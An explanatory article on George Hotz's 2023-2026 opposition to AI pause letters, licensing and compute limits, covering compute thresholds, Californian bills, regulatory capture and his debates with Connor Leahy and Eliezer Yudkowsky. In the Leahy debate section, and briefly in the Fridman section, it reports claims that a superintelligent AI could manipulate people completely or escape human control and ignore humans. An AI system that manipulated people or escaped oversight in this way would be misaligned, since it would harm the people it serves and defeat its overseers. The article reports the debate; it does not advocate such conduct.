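# George Hotz's opposition to AI regulation, compute limits and pause proposals

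## What was proposed in 2023, and what did Hotz say about it?

George Hotz (born in 1989), known online as geohot, is an American programmer and security hacker. In 2023 he became an outspoken opponent of proposals to restrict who may build and run powerful AI. He first became known for unlocking devices. The encyclopedia article *George Hotz* credits him with the first reported removal of the iPhone's SIM lock, which tied the phone to one network, in August 2007, when he was seventeen. In January 2010 he broke into the PlayStation 3, and a year later he posted the console's private key on his website. Sony sued, and the two sides settled in April 2011 on the condition that he never again hack a Sony product. In September 2015 he founded comma.ai, which uses machine learning to build driver-assistance systems. He stopped managing it day to day in 2022 and left in November 2025. His other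 long-running project is tinygrad, a deliberately small software framework for building and running neural networks. According to his blog, geohot, he began it in October 2020 as a toy project to teach himself how such networks work. The tiny corp, which he founded in November 2022, now develops tinygrad and sells computers for AI.

Hotz had met a regulator on his own account years before anyone asked the US Senate to license AI. comma.ai planned to sell a device called the comma one, which drivers would add to cars they already owned. In October 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, asked the company how the device complied with federal motor vehicle safety standards. Hotz's company cancelled the product. A month later it published its driving software, openpilot, as open source, so that anyone could copy and modify it. The regulator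 had asked for information, and the decision to withdraw was the company's own. (An earlier cease-and-desist letter, which is easy to confuse with this one, came from the California Department of Motor Vehicles after Hotz demonstrated a self-driving Acura on Interstate 280.)

Any link between this episode and Hotz's later politics is a guess, though he may well have learned from it that published code is much harder to call back than a product on a shelf. In Latent Space's *Commoditizing the Petaflop*, a podcast interview from June 2023, a host suggested that comma.ai sold its hardware as a "dev kit" because of government pressure. Hotz said the label had nothing to do with the government. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for George Hotz*, from a three-hour conversation recorded earlier but released later that month, covers both comma.ai and AI regulation but does not mention 2016.

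### A pause, a licence and a limit

The proposals Hotz faced in 2023 came from different people and would have worked in different ways. The earliest was an open letter published in March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI open letter*, reproduced its call for all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Laboratories were to stop voluntarily, in a way outsiders could verify, and governments were to impose a moratorium if they refused. A pause in this sense halts the training of more powerful models, either for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold, but does not require anyone to switch off existing ones.

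The six-month pause was meant to allow time for more permanent measures. Fortune (2023) reported that the letter also called for new public authorities to oversee advanced AI and track the large data centres used to train it, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and more public funding for safety research. Signatories were therefore asking for both a temporary halt and a permanent regulator, which matters for any guess about what Hotz thought of the letter.

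The letter's signatories held mixed positions on open AI. Hendrix (2023), in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems*, counted more than 1,000 names in the first days, including the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. Mostaque's company had published the weights (learned parameters) of the image generator Stable Diffusion, so anyone with suitable hardware could run it. Hotz had rewritten that model for tinygrad. By September the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, but no pause had followed. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had never expected the companies to stop, and that their executives were caught in a "race to the bottom".

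Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. He proposed a new federal agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke its safety standards. He also wanted independent experts to audit the models. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission to build or release certain models. The requirement has no end date, and the largest projects can continue if the agency approves of whoever runs them.

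The remaining proposals target compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, calls it a key driver of AI progress. Compute is also easier for regulators to monitor than algorithms, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count.

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while a petaflop (PFLOPS) is a speed of a million billion operations per second. The total equals the speed multiplied by the running time in seconds.

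A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply, though the training itself stays legal. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* identifies President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 as the first real example. The order, which President Trump later revoked, required developers to report models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. According to *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, the order set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models that work on DNA or RNA, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies extra scrutiny at 10^25.

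A compute cap is harsher, because it bans training runs or hardware clusters above a set size. A later example is on the website of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Their page *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals* suggests that the law might forbid a person to own more than about eight unmonitored H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chip of that period. Nine H100s would cost at least $270,000. They concede that nobody knows where the danger begins, and would rather set the limit too low than too high.

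A threshold and a cap can affect the same machine very differently. Hotz estimated that one human brain runs at 20 petaflops, and in May 2023 he priced a machine of that speed at about $1 million. Running continuously at full speed, it would take roughly 160 years to perform 10^26 operations and about 16 years to reach the European threshold, so its owner could ignore both thresholds. But an H100 runs at about one petaflop in the arithmetic that training commonly uses, so the machine is more than twice the size of an eight-chip cluster, and owning it would be illegal under the cap.

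The proposals can also be combined. A licensing agency needs a rule for deciding who has to apply, and a compute threshold is an obvious candidate. The March letter could have used one too, but its limit was "more powerful than GPT-4", which is hard to apply because OpenAI kept that model's size secret.

### The record

Hotz responded to these proposals in passing, mostly in speech. The statements below date from a twelve-week period in 2023. The two June dates are release dates. Hotz spoke to Fridman first, and he refers to that conversation on Latent Space.

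- 24 May: on his blog, geohot, he announces that the tiny corp has raised about $5 million, and warns that large organisations may come to control most of the world's compute. The post does not discuss licences, caps or a pause.
- 20 June: on Latent Space he talks about Altman's testimony, the risk of a government clampdown on computing hardware, and whether AI companies have the public's interests at heart.
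- 30 June: on the Lex Fridman Podcast he defends the open release of models, predicts the effect of AI and GPU regulation on his own sales, and attacks OpenAI for going to Congress.
- August: on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk he debates Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture. Hotz opens with intelligence and power, Leahy with alignment (making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend) and with the difficulty of getting people to coordinate. They go on to individual sovereignty, and to whether life is better in America or Somalia.
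- 15 August: he debates Yudkowsky on the Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). Hotz thinks a sudden explosion in AI capabilities unlikely; Yudkowsky replies that a gradual advance could be just as deadly.

These remarks are informal. Hotz talks fast, jokes a good deal and sometimes takes things back, so positions he repeats deserve more weight than a single good line. On Fridman's show, for example, he gave a qualified yes when asked whether AI would almost surely kill everyone, but on Latent Space he said that he had been too quick to say so and did not really believe it.

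Hotz has repeated his objection to Altman's appearance. Asked on Latent Space what had convinced him that he had to build the tiny corp, he answered, "Seeing Sam Altman go in front of Congress." He told Fridman that he minded the appearance more than OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-4's weights. But he had founded the company six months before the hearing, and he announced its funding only eight days after it, which is very little time to raise $5 million from scratch. The hearing probably made him more committed to a plan he already had.

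Altman proposed licences for developers, but Hotz's answer did not discuss what a licence would require or which developers would need one. He instead wondered whether the government would nationalise Nvidia or "clamp down on accessibility of ML compute" (ML is machine learning). The danger he named was a clampdown on hardware, which he wanted to make structurally impossible. He did accuse OpenAI of self-interest in the Fridman interview, but over publicity rather than licences. He said it had used AI safety to hype itself when it released GPT-2, an earlier model.

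Hotz's most explicit remark on compute is partly a sales pitch. He told Fridman that whenever politicians "start to pass AI regulation or GPU regulation", sales of his computers would jump, as gun sales do when politicians talk about gun control. The United States had no compute threshold at that point, and Biden's order was still months away, but the idea was already being discussed. A week before the episode came out, Wiblin and Harris (2023) published *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, a long interview with one of its main advocates, with one chapter on export restrictions and another titled "Compute governance is happening". Hotz never separated thresholds from caps. His worry about access to hardware applies to a cap, or a rule on who may buy chips, but much less to a reporting duty at 10^26 FLOP, so anyone who quotes him against such thresholds is extending his argument.

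In the same minute of the Fridman interview, Hotz called himself an "informational anarchist" but said he wants a state in the physical world, because he lives there. Graphics chips are physical objects, so this distinction alone does not rule out limits on them, but his remark about GPU regulation leaves little doubt that he opposes such limits.

Hotz mentions the March letter in neither the tiny corp post nor the Fridman interview, and no direct comment by him on it has come to light. His view can only be inferred, and the evidence is mixed. He told Fridman that he could respect the position that nobody should have powerful AI, as he could the position that nobody should have guns, but not the position that "Only the trusted authorities should have access to this." A halt that binds every laboratory equally looks more like the first position on AI than the second, at least while it lasts.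 But OpenAI would have kept GPT-4 throughout, and the letter also called for permanent authorities to oversee developers and data centres afterwards. Given how he reacted to Altman, it is hard to imagine him signing.

Hotz would probably have doubted that the laboratories could stop even if they wanted to. In the same interview he asked whether Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, could shut down google.com. Hotz thought Pichai had the technical means but would soon lose his job if he tried, because the board and shareholders would not accept the lost revenue. He said the same held for AI: "There's no button." Tegmark explained the letter's failure in a similar way, but he saw it as a reason for government action.

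When Hotz says in the Fridman interview that the one political position he cannot stand is "deceleration", he is talking about people who think that using less energy is a moral duty, not about the letter. His praise for effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress, does not settle his view of the letter either. The benefit he had in mind was cheap food, and soon afterwards, on Latent Space, he dismissed the movement as people complaining on Twitter.

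## Why does Hotz think regulation would protect the leading AI companies?

Hotz distrusted Sam Altman's Senate testimony partly because of Altman himself. On Latent Space he paired Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Both men had asked Congress to regulate their own industries. Listeners in June 2023 would have recognized the insult, because FTX had collapsed the previous November and Bankman-Fried was awaiting trial for fraud, of which a jury convicted him that autumn.

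The comparison is a jibe, but Bankman-Fried's history does give some reason to distrust founders who ask for rules. In 2022 he backed a Senate bill that would have put much of the crypto trade under a federal regulator. Developers of decentralised exchanges, which run as published code with no company in the middle, complained that they could not follow rules designed around a firm like FTX. Hotz suspects OpenAI of something very similar. The bill died after FTX collapsed, though, and the collapse also supports the case for rules, because fraud ruined FTX's customers and a competent regulator might have caught it.

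On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hotz accused OpenAI of dishonestly citing safety, first to promote GPT-2 and then to justify its secrecy about GPT-4. He accepted that keeping a model's weights private is ordinary business. The GPT-2 charge is hard to settle. OpenAI withheld the largest version in February 2019, citing fears of misuse, and got a lot of press for it. It released the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. This is consistent with either excessive caution or clever marketing. Hotz overstates his case on GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size and training method, and listed competition first. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the weightier reason at the time.

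These complaints reflect a general view Hotz described to Fridman, that the people who gain power are rarely the ones you would want to have it. He said the alignment problem that worries him is between himself and the AI company. He worries less that a model will disobey its makers than that it will obey them, because they may intend something bad for him. He said a superintelligent agent could manipulate people completely. When Fridman suggested that it might just move past them, Hotz answered, "It's other humans using the machine that are going to do that to you."

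He does not expect a government to protect him from such people either. On Latent Space he spoke of "large organizations in the government, but of course I repeat myself". If big companies and the state are one thing, a regulator cannot restrain the companies. According to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, a later Hotz essay describes a few laboratories, funded by cloud companies and increasingly entangled with governments, that decide what everyone else will depend on.

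Hotz never laid this out as a formal argument, but he makes three claims. The first is that the leading companies ask for rules out of self-interest. The second is that rules burden smaller rivals more than they burden the leading companies. The third is that a regulator set up to restrain the leading companies ends up serving them, which economists call regulatory capture. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a company might ask for rules out of fear, and the rules might still crush its competitors.

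### Do the leading companies want regulation?

Altman anticipated the accusation and told the senators that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. He said he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, but added that they would still have to comply with some rules, since a smaller model can also do great harm. Later that week he wrote on Twitter that regulatory capture is bad and that the government should not regulate models below a capability threshold.

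In private, Altman had thought about how to keep competitors out. Willison (2026), a programmer and longtime blogger, reproduced an email in which Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or anyone else did. Altman thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email is good evidence for Hotz's view of Altman's motives, but it complicates the case for Hotz's remedy of more open releases, because Altman proposed using one to hold back new rivals.

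The best test of what companies want is how they react to an actual bill. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, plus expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut down models under their control. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did the start-up investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. Anthropic, which had won several amendments, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, and Elon Musk, who owned the rival laboratory xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it did not cover smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

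If incumbents wanted regulation to keep out competitors, most of them missed a good opportunity to get it. A defender of Hotz could reply that they were waiting for better rules. OpenAI did say that such rules should come from the federal government, and a company may well prefer a licence it helps to design over lawsuits it cannot control. But if self-interest explains both asking for rules and fighting them, it does not predict much. Altman also backed away from his own licensing idea, telling another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. It is hard to see why he would say this if he still thought licensing would protect OpenAI from competitors.

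In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a less strict law without its predecessor's audits and lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Developers who train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish information about it and report serious safety incidents. Only those that also have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI did not, and urged Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. So the claim that leading firms ask for regulation fits Anthropic in 2025 fairly well, OpenAI mainly in 2023, and Meta hardly at all.

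### Who would bear the cost?

Large firms can absorb a fixed cost more easily than small ones. If complying with a hypothetical new rule cost every developer $5 million, the expense would have used up the tiny corp's entire 2023 funding round, but only 0.05% of a $10 billion company budget.

The arithmetic is right, but neither Californian bill would have imposed that cost on the tiny corp. In 2023 the company was offering a $15,000 computer, the tinybox, which Latent Space listed at 738 teraflops. If Hotz had spent his entire funding round on tinyboxes at the retail price, he would have owned 333 of them. Running at full speed, they would have needed about 13 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. SB 1047's $100 million cost threshold was also out of reach, at twenty times what he had raised.

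Exemptions of this kind answer the simplest version of the worry but don't remove it, because the firms they spare are mostly too small to threaten OpenAI or Google. A challenger that wants to compete at the frontier must eventually cross the threshold, and the hypothetical $5 million bill would add 5% to the cost of its first $100 million training run. As a share of spending, that is a hundred times the incumbent's burden, though a company that can raise $100 million for training could probably cover another $5 million.

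Small firms can also suffer from a rule that does not apply to them. Many start-ups build on models whose weights a larger company gives away. If the law makes that company liable for what strangers do with the weights, it may stop publishing them, and the start-ups would lose their supply. Opponents of SB 1047 made this argument, and the sponsors narrowed the shutdown duty so that it no longer covered copies outside the developer's control. For someone in Hotz's position, this seems a more serious danger than compliance costs, because the tiny corp was never likely to train a frontier model but its customers need good open ones to run.

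The best evidence on how much regulation concentrates a market comes from privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) studied the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. They tracked which outside suppliers of technology, such as advertising and audience measurement tools, more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after enforcement began. After one week of enforcement, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors had fallen by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, measured by the sum of squared market shares. Suppliers owned by Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

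Hotz would predict this result, although his argument doesn't cover how it came about. Nervous customers kept the big names, so small suppliers could lose business without being bankrupted by the paperwork. A hospital or a bank choosing an AI supplier under a new law might easily do the same, even if the law exempted small developers. But the overall changes had faded by the end of 2018 and lasted only in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The privacy law also applies to small firms, whereas the Californian bills were written to exempt them. The study makes a temporary advantage for incumbents quite believable but offers little support for a permanent one.

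### Would a regulator end up serving the companies?

The idea that regulation protects leading companies is much older than the debate over AI. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will pay for lawyers and lobbyists year after year, while each member of the public has too little at stake to bother. In AI, the companies a regulator would oversee also have much of the expertise it needs.

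Nobody can yet test this claim against an American licensing agency for AI, because Congress never created the one Altman proposed. The federal government's actions in 2026 are mixed evidence. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, listed the moves under way that June: an executive order on reviewing AI models, a draft bill in Congress, talk of the government taking shares in the leading laboratories, and an order barring foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Anthropic's most advanced models. The last of these does not look like the work of a captured government, because it cut off many customers of the company that had warned about the dangers of AI more persistently than any of its competitors.

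Restrictions like this may even hurt the leaders most. Willison quoted Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who argued that a frontier laboratory can charge high prices for a new model only until competitors catch up, so every week of government delay shortens the period in which it recovers its costs. Ball also argued that no one will build $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved customers. A company selling last year's level of capability loses little from a delay at the frontier. If Ball is right, a slow licensing process would help the followers, which is the reverse of what Hotz fears. The exception is a newcomer whose only product is awaiting approval, because it has no other revenue.

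"I repeat myself" would be closer to literally true if the government owned part of OpenAI, because the government would then profit when OpenAI's competitors struggled while also writing the rules for those competitors.

Companies can also try to shape a law before any agency exists to administer it. If a leading laboratory drafted its own bill and circulated it in Congress, Hotz could fairly say that it was writing its own rules. But the laboratory would have every reason to go easy on itself, and a law that is easy on a leading laboratory is usually easy on its smaller competitors too. This kind of influence leads to weak regulation, whereas the entrenchment argument depends on strict regulation that burdens the wrong companies.

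### The fear of cheap models

By 2026 Hotz was more specific about what the incumbents were protecting. In a blog post of 12 July he argued that AI will create enormous value but that the leading laboratories will not capture it, because progress comes mostly from better and cheaper computing, which nobody owns. *Geohot on LLMs* (Galstian, 2026) summarises his view that the case against open models is an effort by the laboratories to defend their margins against commodification, which they sometimes present as concern for safety or geopolitics. A product becomes a commodity when buyers stop caring who made it, and its price then falls towards the cost of production.

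Prices that month gave Hotz's argument some support. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* counted new models from Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot within eight days, all priced as though frontier AI were becoming a commodity. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about to be released with open weights. Ball, whom *The Arguments Against Open Source AI are Very Bad* (Bedor, 2026) identifies as being from OpenAI, objected to open models on commercial grounds, not safety grounds, warning that if they came to dominate, AI might become a "public good" rather than a market product.

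If several companies can undercut the leaders within a fortnight, the leaders are not entrenched, and whatever regulation existed by mid-2026 had not entrenched them. But such competition would also give the leaders a much stronger reason to want protection than they had in 2023, when OpenAI was comfortably ahead.

Anthropic rejects the charge. It did not sign a public letter supporting open weights that summer, but Willison quotes its statement that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did call for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's. Such a crackdown would protect Anthropic's revenue, but that doesn't settle whether Amodei is right about the dangers. If he is, the crackdown would also slow down authoritarian governments and make cyberattacks and biological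 attacks less likely.

Hotz extends this suspicion to the warnings themselves. His post of 21 June 2026, *The Doom Justifies the Valuation*, argues that frightening predictions persuade investors that AI companies are worth enormous sums. Readers on the link-sharing site frontpage pointed out weaknesses in this argument. One asked what evidence connects the predictions to the valuations, since institutional investors do not seem to expect mass unemployment. Another said that everyone they knew at Anthropic and OpenAI sincerely believed AI might threaten humanity's existence. A third pointed to the export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model, which were clearly bad for profits, and was told that these companies care more about valuations than profits. That reply answers the objection, but only by making the theory very hard to refute.

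Supporters of open models have interests too. Not Boring's *AI is Oil, Not God* found a commercial motive for nearly all the companies behind the open-weights letter. Dell, for instance, sells machines that open models run on, as does Hotz. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate and kept it shallow. If a financial stake were enough to discredit an argument about open models, it would discredit Hotz's as well as Altman's.

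## Why does he oppose limits on computing power?

Hotz opposes limits on computing power because he thinks whoever controls compute will control AI, since compute is the only ingredient that anybody could realistically lock up. He also sells computers, which would give him reason to object anyway. On Latent Space he said he was grateful that researchers had not developed AI behind closed doors, as they did the atomic bomb, and that the mathematics hardly goes beyond high school. Methods and models can be copied, but they are of little use to a person without a machine to run them on. Supporters of compute governance also see compute as the ingredient that can realistically be controlled, but they conclude that governments should control the chips.

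Hotz likes to measure compute in people, with one person equal to the 20 petaflops he attributes to a human brain. Latent Space calculated that this is equivalent to 64 Nvidia A100 chips. Hotz put comma.ai's own cluster at one and a half people in one June 2023 interview and about two in another. When Fridman objected that people differ, Hotz replied that horses differ too, and we still use horsepower. Serious estimates of the brain's speed differ by factors of a thousand or more, so the unit is better for comparing computers with each other than for judging when one matches a human.

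### Who owns the off switch

Hotz has given another reason for starting the tiny corp besides Altman's Senate appearance. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that tinygrad got him thinking about AI chips, and then about how long the government would wait to nationalise Nvidia if it became a monopoly. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since both mention nationalisation. Hotz told Fridman that he likes Nvidia, but worried that if its chips became ten times better than everyone else's, whoever secured the company would have an enormous advantage.

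Nobody has nationalised Nvidia, though in August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, a struggling chipmaker. The worry about restricted access is better founded. When Hotz gave these interviews, the US had been limiting sales of Nvidia's best chips to China since October 2022, though it had not limited sales to Americans.

He dislikes the cloud for a related reason. He told Fridman that its basic limitation is "who owns the off switch". Someone who rents a computer can lose access overnight if the provider changes its mind or a government pressures the provider. It particularly bothered him that Google would rent out its own AI chips but not sell them. He also thought the cloud was a bad deal for anyone who wasn't renting thousands of chips for years at a time.

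Hotz intends the tiny corp to make a clampdown impossible "structurally", so that nobody has to rely on a promise from a politician or a chip company. It starts with software because most AI code is written for Nvidia's chips and is slow to move to another company's. Hotz told Fridman that a chipmaker had to write and tune about 250 separate routines to support PyTorch, the standard framework, while tinygrad needed about 25 basic operations. If moving code becomes easy, a buyer who can't get Nvidia chips can use someone else's, and a start-up with a decent chip has a chance of selling it. Hotz hoped for 50 competing suppliers, and eventually for chips of his own that anyone could buy.

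In June 2023 this was a long way off. tinygrad ran about five times slower than PyTorch on Nvidia's chips, although on a Qualcomm chip it was twice as fast as Qualcomm's own software. AMD's driver crashed Hotz's computer when he ran AMD's demonstration programs in a loop. He publicly gave up on AMD, then came back after its chief executive, Lisa Su, answered his email and the company sent him a fix.

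The tiny corp's plan offers some protection against the seizure of Nvidia, but even complete success would offer very little against rationing at the chip factory. Nvidia and AMD design their chips, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced ones for both. A government with influence over TSMC could therefore ration compute whatever software people used. Hotz may be aware of this, because he closed the Latent Space interview by promising chip factories, then silicon mines, then a robot that reproduces itself.

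### The debate with Connor Leahy

Hotz doesn't reject all limits on computing power. He discussed them at greatest length in August 2023, when he debated Connor Leahy on Machine Learning Street Talk.

Hotz opened with the example of a chicken farm, where one man rules all the chickens because he is more intelligent than they are. He said that superintelligence did not frighten him, but that he would be frightened if a small group had it and he did not. If only trusted people could get compute, he said, he would be one of the chickens. Leahy agreed that this would be terrible, and thought that a sadist in control of a superintelligence could be worse than a superintelligence nobody controlled. But he doubted that anyone would be able to control one. Unless somebody solved some very hard technical problems, he said, these systems would deal with each other and ignore humans altogether.

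They also disagreed about why people cooperate. Leahy called coordination a technology, and said people have improved it so much that politicians can scream in each other's faces without throwing a punch. Hotz thought people behave because they are terrified. He said that a chimp who meets another chimp in the woods at least stands a chance, while nobody stands a chance against the FBI. Leahy asked why he didn't live in Somalia, then. Hotz admitted that he wasn't strong enough, and said America was a better place to build a way out.

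Leahy had earlier proposed a temporary limit on FLOP on the podcast Bankless, and Hotz brought it up twice. The first time, Hotz said he more or less agreed with the idea, since AI could become very dangerous at some point, but thought Leahy's numbers were far too low. He said models like GPT-3 and GPT-4 amounted to some fast freelancers, and that things would get scary when a computer could do "a humanity's training run", meaning all the thinking in human history, in 24 hours.

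That is a very high bar. At 20 petaflops each, the world's eight billion people perform about 5 × 10^33 operations in a year, which is 50 million times the threshold President Biden's order set that autumn. The total for all of human history would be far larger.

Leahy accepted that the right limit was debatable. He wanted a low one partly out of caution, to give researchers a few years to learn how intelligence scales. He also suspected that current methods waste most of their compute. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but can build far deadlier weapons because they have learned better ways of thinking. A model no larger than GPT-4, he thought, might gain as much from better software. Hotz guessed that the waste was perhaps a factor of ten, nowhere near a million.

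About half an hour later Hotz proposed instead that the limit be a percentage of the world's compute and "absolutely not" a total number of FLOP. He said he would support a regulation that stopped any organisation from acquiring 51%, or perhaps 20%, and that he especially did not want one training run to use a large share. The figure of 51% comes from cryptocurrency, where anyone with more than half of a network's computing power can rewrite its recent records.

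So his joke to Fridman about GPU regulation and gun sales doesn't represent his position well. Hotz opposes rules that hold everyone's compute below a fixed level, at least at any level proposed so far, but would accept a rule that stops one owner from getting too far ahead. Such a rule would be difficult to administer. To calculate any owner's percentage, a regulator would need to know how much compute exists and who has it. That would require a register of chips, which is a large part of what advocates of compute governance want. A 20% cap would also allow five owners to hold everything, and Hotz didn't say who would enforce it against a government, the owner he fears most.

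Leahy objected that a share of compute measures power only if everybody has equally good software, and that the leading laboratories know tricks that others don't. Hotz suggested forcing the laboratories to publish. He made the remark in passing, but it was surprising because he had told Fridman that companies could reasonably keep their weights private.

Leahy also believed that more than a hundred actors already had enough compute to "break the world" if they found the right software. Hotz said that if the two of them discovered such an algorithm in their basements, he would post it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, because otherwise federal agents would come and take it. He didn't believe in sudden million-fold improvements, and thought a ten-fold one would not upset the balance of power. Leahy replied that if a ten-fold improvement put a genius on one cheap machine, its owner could run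 a thousand of them and set them to work on the next improvement. Hotz is much more optimistic that many rival AIs would hold such an owner back.

Near the end, Leahy asked about a doomsday weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen. Hotz said that in such a world we are dead no matter what. He said preventing it would take an unbelievable degree of tyranny, and that he would rather die. Leahy thought large numbers of people could agree to a pact without tyranny, but Hotz accepted this only for groups small enough that the members know each other. Evidence could show that Hotz is wrong to predict that governments would abuse a limit, but it probably can't settle whether death is better than tyranny, which is a matter of values. Many people who don't share his preference would also die if the weapon weren't prevented.

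### What the limits would catch

The thresholds governments have adopted are far too high to affect Hotz's customers. At 738 teraflops, a single tinybox would need about 136 billion seconds, or 4,300 years, to perform 10^26 operations.

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, published a stricter proposal, a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The table assumes that the machines run at full speed, which never happens in real training.

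| Training compute | Rule | One tinybox | One "person" (20 petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | US order of 2023, since revoked: reporting, for models of DNA or RNA | 4.3 years | 2 months |
| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty: ban | 43 years | 19 months |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act: extra scrutiny | 430 years | 16 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | US order of 2023, since revoked: reporting, for models in general | 4,300 years | 160 years |

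Only the American rule for biological models could plausibly have applied to a rich hobbyist. Twenty-seven tinyboxes, which cost about $400,000 and provide what Hotz calls one "person" of compute, would have passed its threshold in two months. The owner would then only have had to file a report.

Renting computing power is an easier way to cross a training threshold than buying it. Hotz said in 2023 that 20 petaflops rented for $100 an hour. At that rate, 10^25 operations would have cost about $14 million and 10^26 about $139 million. Training thresholds therefore apply mainly to wealthy companies, whether or not they own chips.

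Biden's order included a hardware rule that required the owners of very large clusters to report them. The threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or 5,000 "persons" in Hotz's unit of computing power, and reaching it with tinyboxes would have cost $2 billion. Hotz has good reason to fear the stricter rule in the draft treaty, which would require any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, to sit in a facility that inspectors monitor. That limit is twice the eight-chip cap that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but 16 H100s run at about 16 petaflops, which is still less than one person. If inspectors counted gaming cards by their speed, someone could keep at most 21 tinyboxes at home, and comma.ai would have had to move the cluster on which it trains its driving software.

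### Running a model and training one

Even without limits on computing power, cheap boxes like the tinybox would only partly spread control of AI, for a reason Hotz himself explained. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange data. On Latent Space, he said that Nvidia's data-centre chips exchange 600 gigabytes a second, compared with 60 inside a tinybox and an eighth of a gigabyte over a fast internet connection. A tinybox could therefore train models of up to about 7 billion parameters, a tenth of what he thought practical on the big clusters, and he was "very bearish" about joining boxes over the internet to train larger models. Running a finished model over the internet works because little data goes in or out.

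He was somewhat too pessimistic about training. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines spread over three continents by having them exchange updates much less often than usual. But the machines were servers with eight H100s each, not home computers, and the run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

Buyers of a tinybox thus still depend on companies like Meta, whose 65-billion-parameter LLaMA Hotz wanted the machine to run out of the box. Although nobody can switch off a copy already on a buyer's disk, Meta can decline to publish the next model. This matters less for the use Hotz mostly talks about, a personal AI that would protect him from spam, advertising and propaganda. For that he only needs to run a good model, provided it doesn't fall too far behind the models used to write the propaganda.

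### Gaming cards and wall outlets

In 2026 the writer Scott Alexander defended a chip regulation proposal known as Plan A in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Plan A would restrict specialised AI chips and leave consumer electronics alone for now. If production of consumer hardware looked likely to roughly double, governments might ration it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that they could not train AI.

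One reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that laptops were not the worry. This reader had a powerful home computer made from old server parts that had become cheap. They would accept limits only on hardware that needed more electricity than a normal 120-volt outlet could supply, and only if the limit rose as technology improved.

Hotz had designed the tinybox around the same outlet. He told Fridman that its main constraint was a 120-volt, 15-amp circuit. He also planned a bigger machine for the garage that would run off an electric car charger, because that was the most power you could get into a house "without arousing suspicion". By his figures, a charger supplies about 10,000 watts, enough for six tinyboxes, or 4.4 petaflops. In 2023, even an enthusiast with a car charger would have stayed under both the eight-chip and the sixteen-chip cap. But chips do more with each watt every few years,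 so a machine like that will eventually exceed any fixed cap. A rule based on the outlet would avoid this, but it would let home computers grow past whatever level turns out to be dangerous.

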